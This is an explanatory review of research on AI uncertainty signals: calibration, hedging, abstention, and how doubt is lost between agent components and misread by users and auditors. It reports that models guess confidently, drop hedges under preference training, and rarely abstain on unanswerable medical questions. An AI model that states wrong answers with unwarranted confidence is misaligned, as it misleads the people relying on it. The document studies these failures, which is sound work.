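# How uncertainty signals from AI systems are interpreted by users, organisations and institutions

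## What is an uncertainty signal, and what can change when it leaves the AI system?

AI systems make mistakes that often look just like correct answers, so developers build systems that also indicate how far a user should trust an output. An uncertainty signal is any score, word, warning, refusal or record that someone treats as evidence of how unsure an AI system is. A large body of research examines how to compute these signals and whether they are accurate. A smaller, newer body examines what happens to them when other software, a user, a manager or an auditor receives them and acts.

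*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an uncertainty signal as a quantity that a person or program receives and treats as evidence of uncertainty. A number in a log file that no person or program reads doesn't qualify, however accurate it is. The paper surveys newer work on systems built around large language models (LLMs), which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

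### The main signals

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it computes a probability for each token that could follow. A common confidence score, described in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. This score applies to one particular wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so token probabilities mix variation in wording with doubt about meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes the averaged score as a measure of fluency, though accuracy rose with it in all eight conditions of the experiment. Outsiders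 often can't see these probabilities because the companies that sell access to the leading models commonly withhold them, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Disagreement between repeated answers can be measured without such access. If the model is asked the same question ten times, with its usual randomness switched on, and seven answers agree, the score is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group only when each implies the other, and the score measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Both scores measure consistency rather than correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a perfect score.

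The easiest method is for a developer to add a line to the question asking the model for a confidence figure from 0 to 100. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 commercial models this way because the method works on all of them, but they caution that the figure may partly reflect the model following instructions or how the request was framed. The figures are also coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of such responses fell on three round numbers.

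Many systems search a collection of documents first and pass the best matches to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval coverage is the extent to which those passages contain what the answer requires. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) explains that a semantic search always returns its closest matches, even if the answer is nowhere in the collection, so the search results don't show when the answer is missing. Designers cannot count on the model to catch the problem either. Chen and colleagues instructed twelve fairly small open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of those questions.

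Hedges (wording that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but") and abstentions (withholding an answer because it may be wrong) reach users in ordinary language, and users can easily read too much into both. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals came on questions about exact words in well-known texts, and most of those refusals concerned copyright, so a reader who took them for doubt would have been mistaken. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) observe in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that if a model hedges everything, its hedges give no information about any particular answer.

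An error rate describes a batch of past outputs under test conditions. It may be the most reliable number available, but a user can't tell from it whether the answer on the screen is wrong.

Researchers don't agree on what uncertainty is. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites Kirchhof and colleagues' view that the standard definitions "directly contradict each other" once a model interacts with a user. So two signals about the same answer can conflict without either being faulty.

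### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If a system marks 100 answers as 80% certain and 80 are right, it is calibrated; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that marks every answer 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its marks don't help the user decide which answers to check.

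Cacioli makes the point with two imaginary models. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B gives its right answers 95% and its wrong ones 60%. It is right 80% of the time, so its average confidence of 88% is too high. Model A scores better on the usual measure of calibration, but a user of Model B can catch every error by checking the answers marked 60%.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

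A recent experiment in mathematics shows how much the two properties can differ in practice. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, and state a probability of success for each. Removing those that turned out to be already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and a flat 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25.

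Still, the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had marked 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician short of time could therefore use the scores to decide which problems to look at first, but should not read them as probabilities. The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking result is less certain, since it rests on nine successes, several of which shared a method of proof, in one field and with one model.

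A model's calibration and discrimination both vary by task, so a claim that a system is "well calibrated" means little unless it names the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on a question-answering task but was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a gap of only 0.1 points between the same model's confidence and accuracy when it had to spot AI-generated portraits. For discrimination, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) describes a model with an overall AUROC of 0.712 that scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

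Weak discrimination also means that a model that withholds doubtful answers will lose many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still loses about 28%. They found AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 in published results on realistic factual questions. They think this loss is why most developers let their models answer and accept the errors.

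### A framework for following the signal

A good uncertainty score can still mislead when it is passed on. Research on communicating uncertainty predates language models. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) organised the subject around who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. One of its examples is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. A probability of one half expresses doubt about which side is up. Anyone who suspects a trick coin also doubts the assumptions behind that probability, but the figure doesn't show this second doubt.

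That scheme suits an expert addressing an audience. In a deployed AI system a signal may pass through several pieces of software before any person sees it, and its purpose may change on the way. Xia and colleagues built their framework for this chain of handoffs. At each point they record the signal itself (s) and five facts about it:

- What it is about, or its "object of concern" (o). It may concern an output, such as a draft answer or a set of retrieved passages. It may concern whether the information needed to proceed is there, or whether safeguards and operating conditions are good enough.
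- What it is for, or its "decision role" (d). The roles are diagnosis (inspecting or ranking likely errors), control of the system's next step, adjustment of the system between runs, communication, and support for assurance, meaning the work of showing with evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use.
- Where it becomes explicit (r): inside the model, in the system's stored data, in front of a person, or in a lasting record.
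- Whose uncertainty it expresses (a).
- Who acts on it (c), which may be a person or a piece of software.

They write the whole as u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩. The notation is for description, not calculation. It is useful because it makes people state details that they would otherwise leave the next reader to guess.

The field for the signal's role connects most directly with calibration and discrimination, because whether a signal is good depends on what it is used for. Diagnosis needs a signal that puts cases in a useful order, while automatic control needs a threshold that behaves predictably. Communication needs faithful wording. Assurance, according to Xia and colleagues, depends more on scope and traceability than on numerical calibration alone.

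### The contractor's laptop

Xia and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The system searches the policy documents and finds passages on employee spending thresholds but very little on contractors. It stores a note that coverage is poor and uses it to decide whether to search again or go ahead with a draft.

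From there the example follows a different signal, the model's confidence in the draft that it is writing.

| Step | Where it is explicit | What it is about | What it is for | Whose uncertainty | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | Inside the model | The draft answer | Control | The model's | The model |
| Stored score | The system's data | The draft answer | Control | The model's | The system |
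| Staff warning | In front of a person | Whether the decision can go ahead | Communication | The system's | A person |
| Governance record | A lasting document | Operating conditions and controls | Assurance | The system's | An auditor or governance body |

When the system stores the model's confidence as a separate score, only the signal's location and recipient change. The score is still about the draft answer, but other components can now use the score to withhold that answer or send it to a human.

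The staff warning is a much bigger change. If support for the answer remains weak, the employee sees the message "Policy coverage for contractor exceptions appears incomplete; human review recommended." Xia and colleagues count three changes at this step, in the place, the object and the role. Their notation contains two more, since the uncertainty now belongs to the system instead of the model, and a person acts on it instead of software. The signal has also turned from a score into a sentence. So every aspect of the signal changes at the step where it reaches someone who can't inspect the earlier ones.

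The warning in the example is about policy coverage, but the signal it supposedly came from was confidence in a draft. A model can be confident in a draft based on thin coverage, or unsure of one based on ample coverage. The warning is probably more useful to the employee than the confidence score because it identifies what is missing, but it seems to come at least as much from the earlier coverage note as from the score in the table.

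Finally, the organisation collects many such cases into a record showing that questions about contractors often require escalation. The signal now concerns the service as a whole. The escalations could occur because the assistant is unreliable on contractors, because the company never wrote a policy on them, or because someone set the threshold for warnings very cautiously. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but an auditor who sees only the number of escalations can't tell them apart and might wrongly conclude that the assistant is unreliable. The auditor would need to know what triggered each warning, and summaries can easily omit that detail.

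### Three ways to lose the meaning

Xia and colleagues name three failures that can occur at handoffs like these, even when the original signal was sound.

Semantic drift occurs when a signal loses its original meaning because someone restates it in another form. For example, if seven of a model's ten repeated answers agree, a designer might display this as "70% likely to be correct". This turns a measure of agreement into a claim about truth that nobody has tested. Restating a signal in words carries a similar risk. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of text passing from one AI system to another, found that places and key figures survived while hedges and qualifiers soon disappeared. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one component commits to a doubtful intermediate result and the next treats it as a settled premise.

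Object drift means that someone reads uncertainty about one thing as uncertainty about another. An example from Chen and colleagues illustrates this. A system is asked when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and its search returns one passage naming the director as Bong Joon-ho and another about an award the film won in 2019. Both passages are on topic, so a relevance score would be high, but neither contains a birth date. Anyone who trusts the answer because of that score has unknowingly treated uncertainty about the passages as uncertainty about the answer.

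Role mismatch arises when a signal made for one use is put to a more demanding one. In the mathematics experiment, the model's scores were useful for choosing which conjectures to attack first. If a research group had instead used them as a gate, and promised its funders a result on every problem scored between 80% and 89%, it would have promised eight results, but the model solved only three of those problems.

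These failures can easily combine. A rule that releases an answer whenever the relevance score is high commits the second and the third together.

Xia and colleagues conclude that failures in passing uncertainty along are "often semantic before they are numeric". They base "often" on their reading of the literature and give no count of incidents. Better numbers would also help more than their conclusion suggests. If the percentages in the mathematics experiment had been calibrated, the 80% gate would have worked roughly as intended. Object drift is harder to fix, because improving a relevance score does not make it evidence about a director's date of birth.

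They propose that signals should carry information about what they refer to, where they came from and what use they can support. They concede that this is difficult, because richer forms, such as a range of probabilities, preserve more of the original meaning than a single number but are harder to encode in a form that the next component can use. The signals that pass most easily between components are therefore often the least informative.

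### Uptake by people and uptake through documents

Uptake is what a person or institution does with an uncertainty signal. For users, one main form of uptake is reliance, which means letting the AI's output affect a decision. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of "appropriate reliance", the desirable middle, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

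Verification means checking an AI output against something other than the output itself, such as the policy document or a second source. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish verification from reliance and from scepticism, which is the recognition that an answer may need checking. A sceptical user can still rely on the answer, reject it without checking, or check it and miss the error. An experiment that records only people's final decisions can't distinguish these cases, so a warning that seems to have made people more careful may only have made them more likely to reject answers without checking.

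Uptake differs when the signal reaches readers through an audit record, an evaluation report or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting). These readers may never have seen any of the system's outputs, so they depend on whoever wrote the document. They are deciding whether to approve the system, restrict it or keep it running, which is a larger decision than whether to believe one answer. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a case from outside AI, the British government's dossier of September 2002 on Iraq's weapons. The dossier left out, or failed to make clear, expressions of uncertainty in the original intelligence assessments, and its readers could not tell that anything was missing. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, identified these failings but found no deliberate distortion.

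According to Xia and colleagues, there is less research on uncertainty signals the further they travel from the model. Work on what happens inside the model is the most developed, and work on handoffs between software components is moderately developed. There is much less work on people, and the least on institutions. They suggest this is probably because model internals are easier to study, whereas in a workplace controlled measurement is harder and the outcomes that matter are further from the signal.

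This is the judgement of six researchers rather than a count. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists the survey among several that don't start from a documented collection of papers. The survey probably understates how much research exists on individual users. Its section on how people respond to disclosed uncertainty cites two studies, whereas Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 on how people use AI output that may be wrong, though not all of those involve an uncertainty signal.

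Both reviews found little about organisations. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate measure reliance, and only six examine verification. Blanchard and colleagues also found little direct evidence on AI advisers that organisations themselves offer to customers, patients or staff. Xia and colleagues found limited guidance on how uncertainty recorded in documents should affect the conditions for deploying a system, the threshold for reviewing it or the obligations after its release.

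## How much of a system's uncertainty reaches anyone outside it?

Users and institutions can respond only to the uncertainty a system expresses, and uncertainty can be lost at several points before anyone sees it. The model may assign a low probability to an answer but state it confidently. Developers may train it to answer when it should abstain. One component may pass an answer to the next without its confidence score, and the product may hide any uncertainty that remains. Researchers have measured these losses separately, so there is no figure for the total. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests of models rather than products in everyday use.

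### From probabilities to words

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They argue that pretraining naturally produces calibration, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could improve its predictions just by rescaling them.

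Users see a model's written answer rather than the probabilities behind it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the social setting in the instructions. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The quality of these signals also varied widely. Calibration errors reached 44%, and hedging ranged from perfect to backwards, with models hedging right answers more than wrong ones.

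This shows that a model's wording can be a poor guide to whether it is right. It doesn't prove that the wording departed from the model's internal confidence, because the social setting may have changed that confidence too. Some of the wording does seem to follow common usage rather than the model's confidence, though. The hedges and confident phrases most common in public collections of text also tended to be the most common in the models' answers.

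Hedges can also be too rare to help. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, about 60% of its responses were wrong and unhedged.

Post-training can worsen some uncertainty signals and improve others. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that training on human preferences worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved that of the percentages models state when asked, though users have to know to ask for them.

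### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.3 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, even a one-in-365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday.

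If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and not answering scores 0, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, error costs 1 | Expected score, error costs 3 |
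|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Any (abstains) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that an abstention may score below a fair answer containing made-up details.

The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how this scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. With the safeguard on, each model answered every question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published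 scores and may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Scoring also affects which model looks better. GPT-5 beats Claude by 12 points on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, Claude is slightly ahead (0.07 to 0.05). Kalai and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare models.

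They then stated the scoring rule in each question. Without the safeguard, when abstaining earned half a point, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, Grok 4's score on the penalty scale rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. So the models could identify some of their doubtful answers, but by default they gave those answers anyway. They could not identify enough of them when the penalties were larger. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

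The claim that benchmarks cause the guessing is an inference from incentives, although the arithmetic behind it is beyond dispute. Neither paper trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that abstaining loses too many correct answers. If so, models would guess even if every benchmark penalised errors, as long as users wanted those answers. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold is less realistic.

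The scoring argument also explains why models don't abstain more fully than it explains why they don't hedge. A multiple-choice benchmark records only which option the model picked, so "probably B" scores the same as "B".

### Do people prefer confident answers?

A more likely cause of the missing hedges is training on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model learns this preference, and the assistant learns to sound sure. This account comes from a review of earlier work and adds no new measurements.

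Ulmer and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues of how reward models score different wordings. Plain statements scored higher than statements with phrases such as "I'm certain", and hedged statements received negative scores. Models without preference training leaned less towards confident wording. Leng and colleagues also found a bias towards high-certainty answers, both in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on preferences.

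The training seems to favour unqualified statements more than emphatic ones. This is bad for readers because an unqualified statement looks the same whether the model's internal confidence was 95% or 40%.

This is still indirect evidence about people. Raters are not ordinary users, and they may have marked hedged answers down because those answers were vaguer or less helpful in other ways. Research on human speakers suggests that the preference for confidence may also fade. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient. A rater who compares two answers without checking either won't find out if the confident one is wrong, so the training may reflect people's first impressions rather than the judgement they would make later.

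Preference training doesn't have to discourage models from expressing uncertainty. In a method called LACIE, developers choose the preferred answers by considering whether the answer is correct and whether a simulated listener accepts it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The same training can therefore make a model more accurate while removing the wording that would help users spot the remaining errors.

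Those errors are most common on obscure subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented concepts, cites evidence that models make up more about concepts that appear less often in their training text. It points out that medicine and law are full of rare terms, and that people consult models in these fields because they lack the expertise to judge the answers.

### A medical test of abstention

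In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain when a medical question lacks the information needed to answer it. They used GPT-4.1-mini to delete key details from multiple-choice questions written for medical exams and training, and added an option to abstain. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was the right response for 77.55% of them.

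Annotators agreed with about five in seven of the model's abstentions (71.43% precision). But the model abstained in only about one in eight of the cases where they thought it should (13.16% recall). In the rest, someone relying on the model would have received an answer even though the question didn't contain enough information for one.

The model's 71% precision is no better than chance, although Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. A model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 78%, because that share of the questions called for abstention. The three percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 49 questions, in which the model abstained on 5 of the 38 that called for it and 2 of the 11 that didn't. With numbers this small, the low recall is a fairly safe finding, but the precision figure is almost no evidence of whether the abstentions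 were well placed.

Across the wider set of models, offering an option to abstain increased measured uncertainty more than deleting crucial details did. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Switching on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, which makes them reason at length before answering, raised accuracy slightly and lowered abstention slightly. Abstaining is also easier in an exam that lists it as an option than in a chat, where the model has to decide to abstain without being offered the choice.

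### How a chain of components loses the doubt

More and more AI systems are agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as web search. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* explains why uncertainty tends to get lost between the steps. A search tool accepts a single query as text. If an agent gives three possible queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, it sends the first. It would send exactly the same text if the probabilities were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so the query alone does not show whether the agent strongly preferred it or was nearly undecided.

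One of the paper's examples starts with the question of where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The handoffs go as follows:

1. The agent searches for the composer's birthplace.
2. The results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. Some give Zimmer's birthplace, and others are about Howard or the film.
3. The agent passes on a tidy summary, which states that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany.
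4. The next component receives the summary without any mention of a second composer, and can now answer "Germany".

A fact-checking component might not catch the problem. It could look up Zimmer's birthplace, find that he was born in Germany and approve the answer. The doubt was about which composer the question meant, and the summary had already removed it.

The example is invented, but the paper also reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times with the help of web search. The researchers labelled a question uncertain if the 20 answers varied widely in meaning. They then measured how well a second component could identify the uncertain questions from what it received. With the answer alone, the AUROC was 0.618, not far above guessing. Adding a numerical score raised it to 0.667, a written description of the doubt to 0.785, and data from the model's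 internal state to 0.874.

The paper uses this to argue that agents should pass on their internal states, because a single number loses too much information. The experiment doesn't fully support that, since the result depends on which number the agent sends. The researchers defined uncertainty by the spread of the 20 answers, so a score measuring that spread would have identified the uncertain questions almost perfectly, although it requires running every question 20 times. Internal states are useless to a human reader and unavailable to most outside companies. For people, the written description was the most informative of the options tested.

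### What the product shows

Even when a usable signal exists, the company selling the system decides whether to display it. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for them. An organisation that builds a service on such a model can't check the model's stated confidence against those probabilities either.

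Many chatbots instead display one fixed notice that the assistant can make mistakes. The notice is true, but because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike, it doesn't help users tell them apart.

Medical disclaimers are slightly more specific, and they have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. For the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, they report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

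The yearly averages cover different sets of models, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The 2025 image figure is also hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, so a simple average of the four models would be about 10%.

Comparing models from a single company avoids both problems, and the decline is still clear. OpenAI's rate on written questions fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5. On mammograms, the rate for successive versions of GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

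Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some answers without a disclaimer may still have contained a useful caution. They tested the models through the developer interface, and a consumer app may add its own notices. They could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared. Models that were more accurate on the images tended to include fewer of them. This could reflect a deliberate decision that warnings had become less necessary, or a general shift towards confident wording.

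It is less clear how much information patients have lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, which suggests that the disclaimers depended more on the topic than on the risk of error. Disclaimers on answers about images were somewhat better targeted, appearing more often on high-risk cases such as suspicious mammograms. From most of these disclaimers, patients could learn what kind of adviser they were using, but little about whether a particular answer was doubtful.

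### Recent models

Hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, have become much less common since the early language models, according to Kalai and colleagues. Models have learned more facts, and some also abstain more often. OpenAI's post on the 2025 research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model was two percentage points less accurate but made about a third as many errors.

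A useful way to compare models is by how often they abstained instead of giving a wrong answer, counting only the questions they did not get right. The share is about 1% for o4-mini and 67% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. From the earlier table, it is roughly 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, 14% for the full-size GPT-5, and less than 10% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The measure is imperfect, since a model could get 100% by never answering, but it separates a model's knowledge from its disclosure of uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but was among the least likely to abstain when it did not have the right answer.

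The same pattern appears in a newer model on a different test. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and has since superseded, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was a record at the time, but the commentary site Live in the Future reports that the model gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when a question went beyond its knowledge. On those figures, it answered more than a third of all the questions wrongly and abstained on only about one in twenty.

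## What do people think an AI means by "likely" or "85% confident"?

When a chatbot does express doubt, the user usually sees a percentage or a word such as "likely" and has to decide what it means. Psychologists had studied how people interpret such expressions from each other for decades before language models existed, and their findings explain much of what researchers now see with AI. Nearly all of this evidence is about individual readers. Some organisations have official vocabularies for probability, but the main tests of those vocabularies described below used members of the public.

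### One word, many numbers

People attach very different numbers to the same word. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Van der Bles and colleagues report that each person tends to be fairly consistent, but that people differ widely from one another. One reader might always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. If both agree that an event is likely, they may not notice that they have different probabilities in mind.

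Some studies dispute that even individuals interpret these words consistently, because the probability a person assigns to a word also depends on the event. Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common. They also read it as higher when the event is serious. In an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, which Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a greater chance of deafness than of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

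A likely reason is that speakers soften bad news, and listeners know this and correct for it. That correction is often sensible between people, but it could mislead someone reading a chatbot's answer. A patient who reads that a serious side effect is "possible" may raise their estimate of the risk to allow for tact, even if tact did not affect the chatbot's wording. These experiments used human speakers, so we can only guess whether readers make the same correction for AI.

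Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that even weather forecasters trained to pair phrases with numbers translate the phrases differently from one context to another. Listeners tend to prefer numbers, while speakers tend to prefer words. But numbers are also open to interpretation. People treat a round figure such as 65% as an approximation and a figure such as 52% as exact, so a chatbot that prints 87% may seem more precise than it is.

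### A percentage of what?

People can misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them became anxious. They seemed more at ease when he instead told them that three to five of every ten patients have such problems. He had meant the share of patients affected, but when he asked how they had understood the original figure, he found that many had expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

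Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities whether "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, counting any day with at least a little rain. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most popular choice in those four cities was rain for 30% of the time.

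Under both mistaken readings, rain is certain and only its time or place is unknown, whereas under the correct reading it may not rain at all.

When they answered in their own words, several participants thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. The multiple-choice results may slightly exaggerate the confusion, because "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase and many people just restated the probability when they answered freely. But *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), a University of Washington report on American research, describes the same misreadings of area and time.

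Seeing more probability forecasts did very little to help people understand them. Dutch media had published rain probabilities since 1975 and Greek media didn't publish them at all, yet the correct reading was not clearly more common in Amsterdam than in Athens. The Dutch weather institute may have added to the confusion. Its website explained the percentage as the meteorologist's degree of certainty, but a table beside the explanation translated 10–30% as rain "almost nowhere". In Italy, a meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists turned percentages into a plain forecast of rain or no rain. These are anecdotes, but they show institutions changing the meaning of a probability before the public sees it.

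The misreadings had only a small effect on one everyday decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% among those who read the forecast correctly, 53.5% among those who took the percentage to mean how much of the time it would rain, and 50.6% among those who took it to mean how much of the region would get rain. A wrong interpretation can be harmless when little is at stake, but the Prozac patients worried about a risk they had misunderstood.

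### Do models use the words as people do?

Two papers appear to disagree about whether language models use probability words as people do, mostly because they measured different things. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, report that models follow human usage closely. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report that models' usage differs substantially from people's.

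Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model was given the expressions one at a time and rated each one ten times. They compared the averages with a benchmark compiled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and almost always gave the expected 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree most about this word, with one group placing it near zero and another near 50%.

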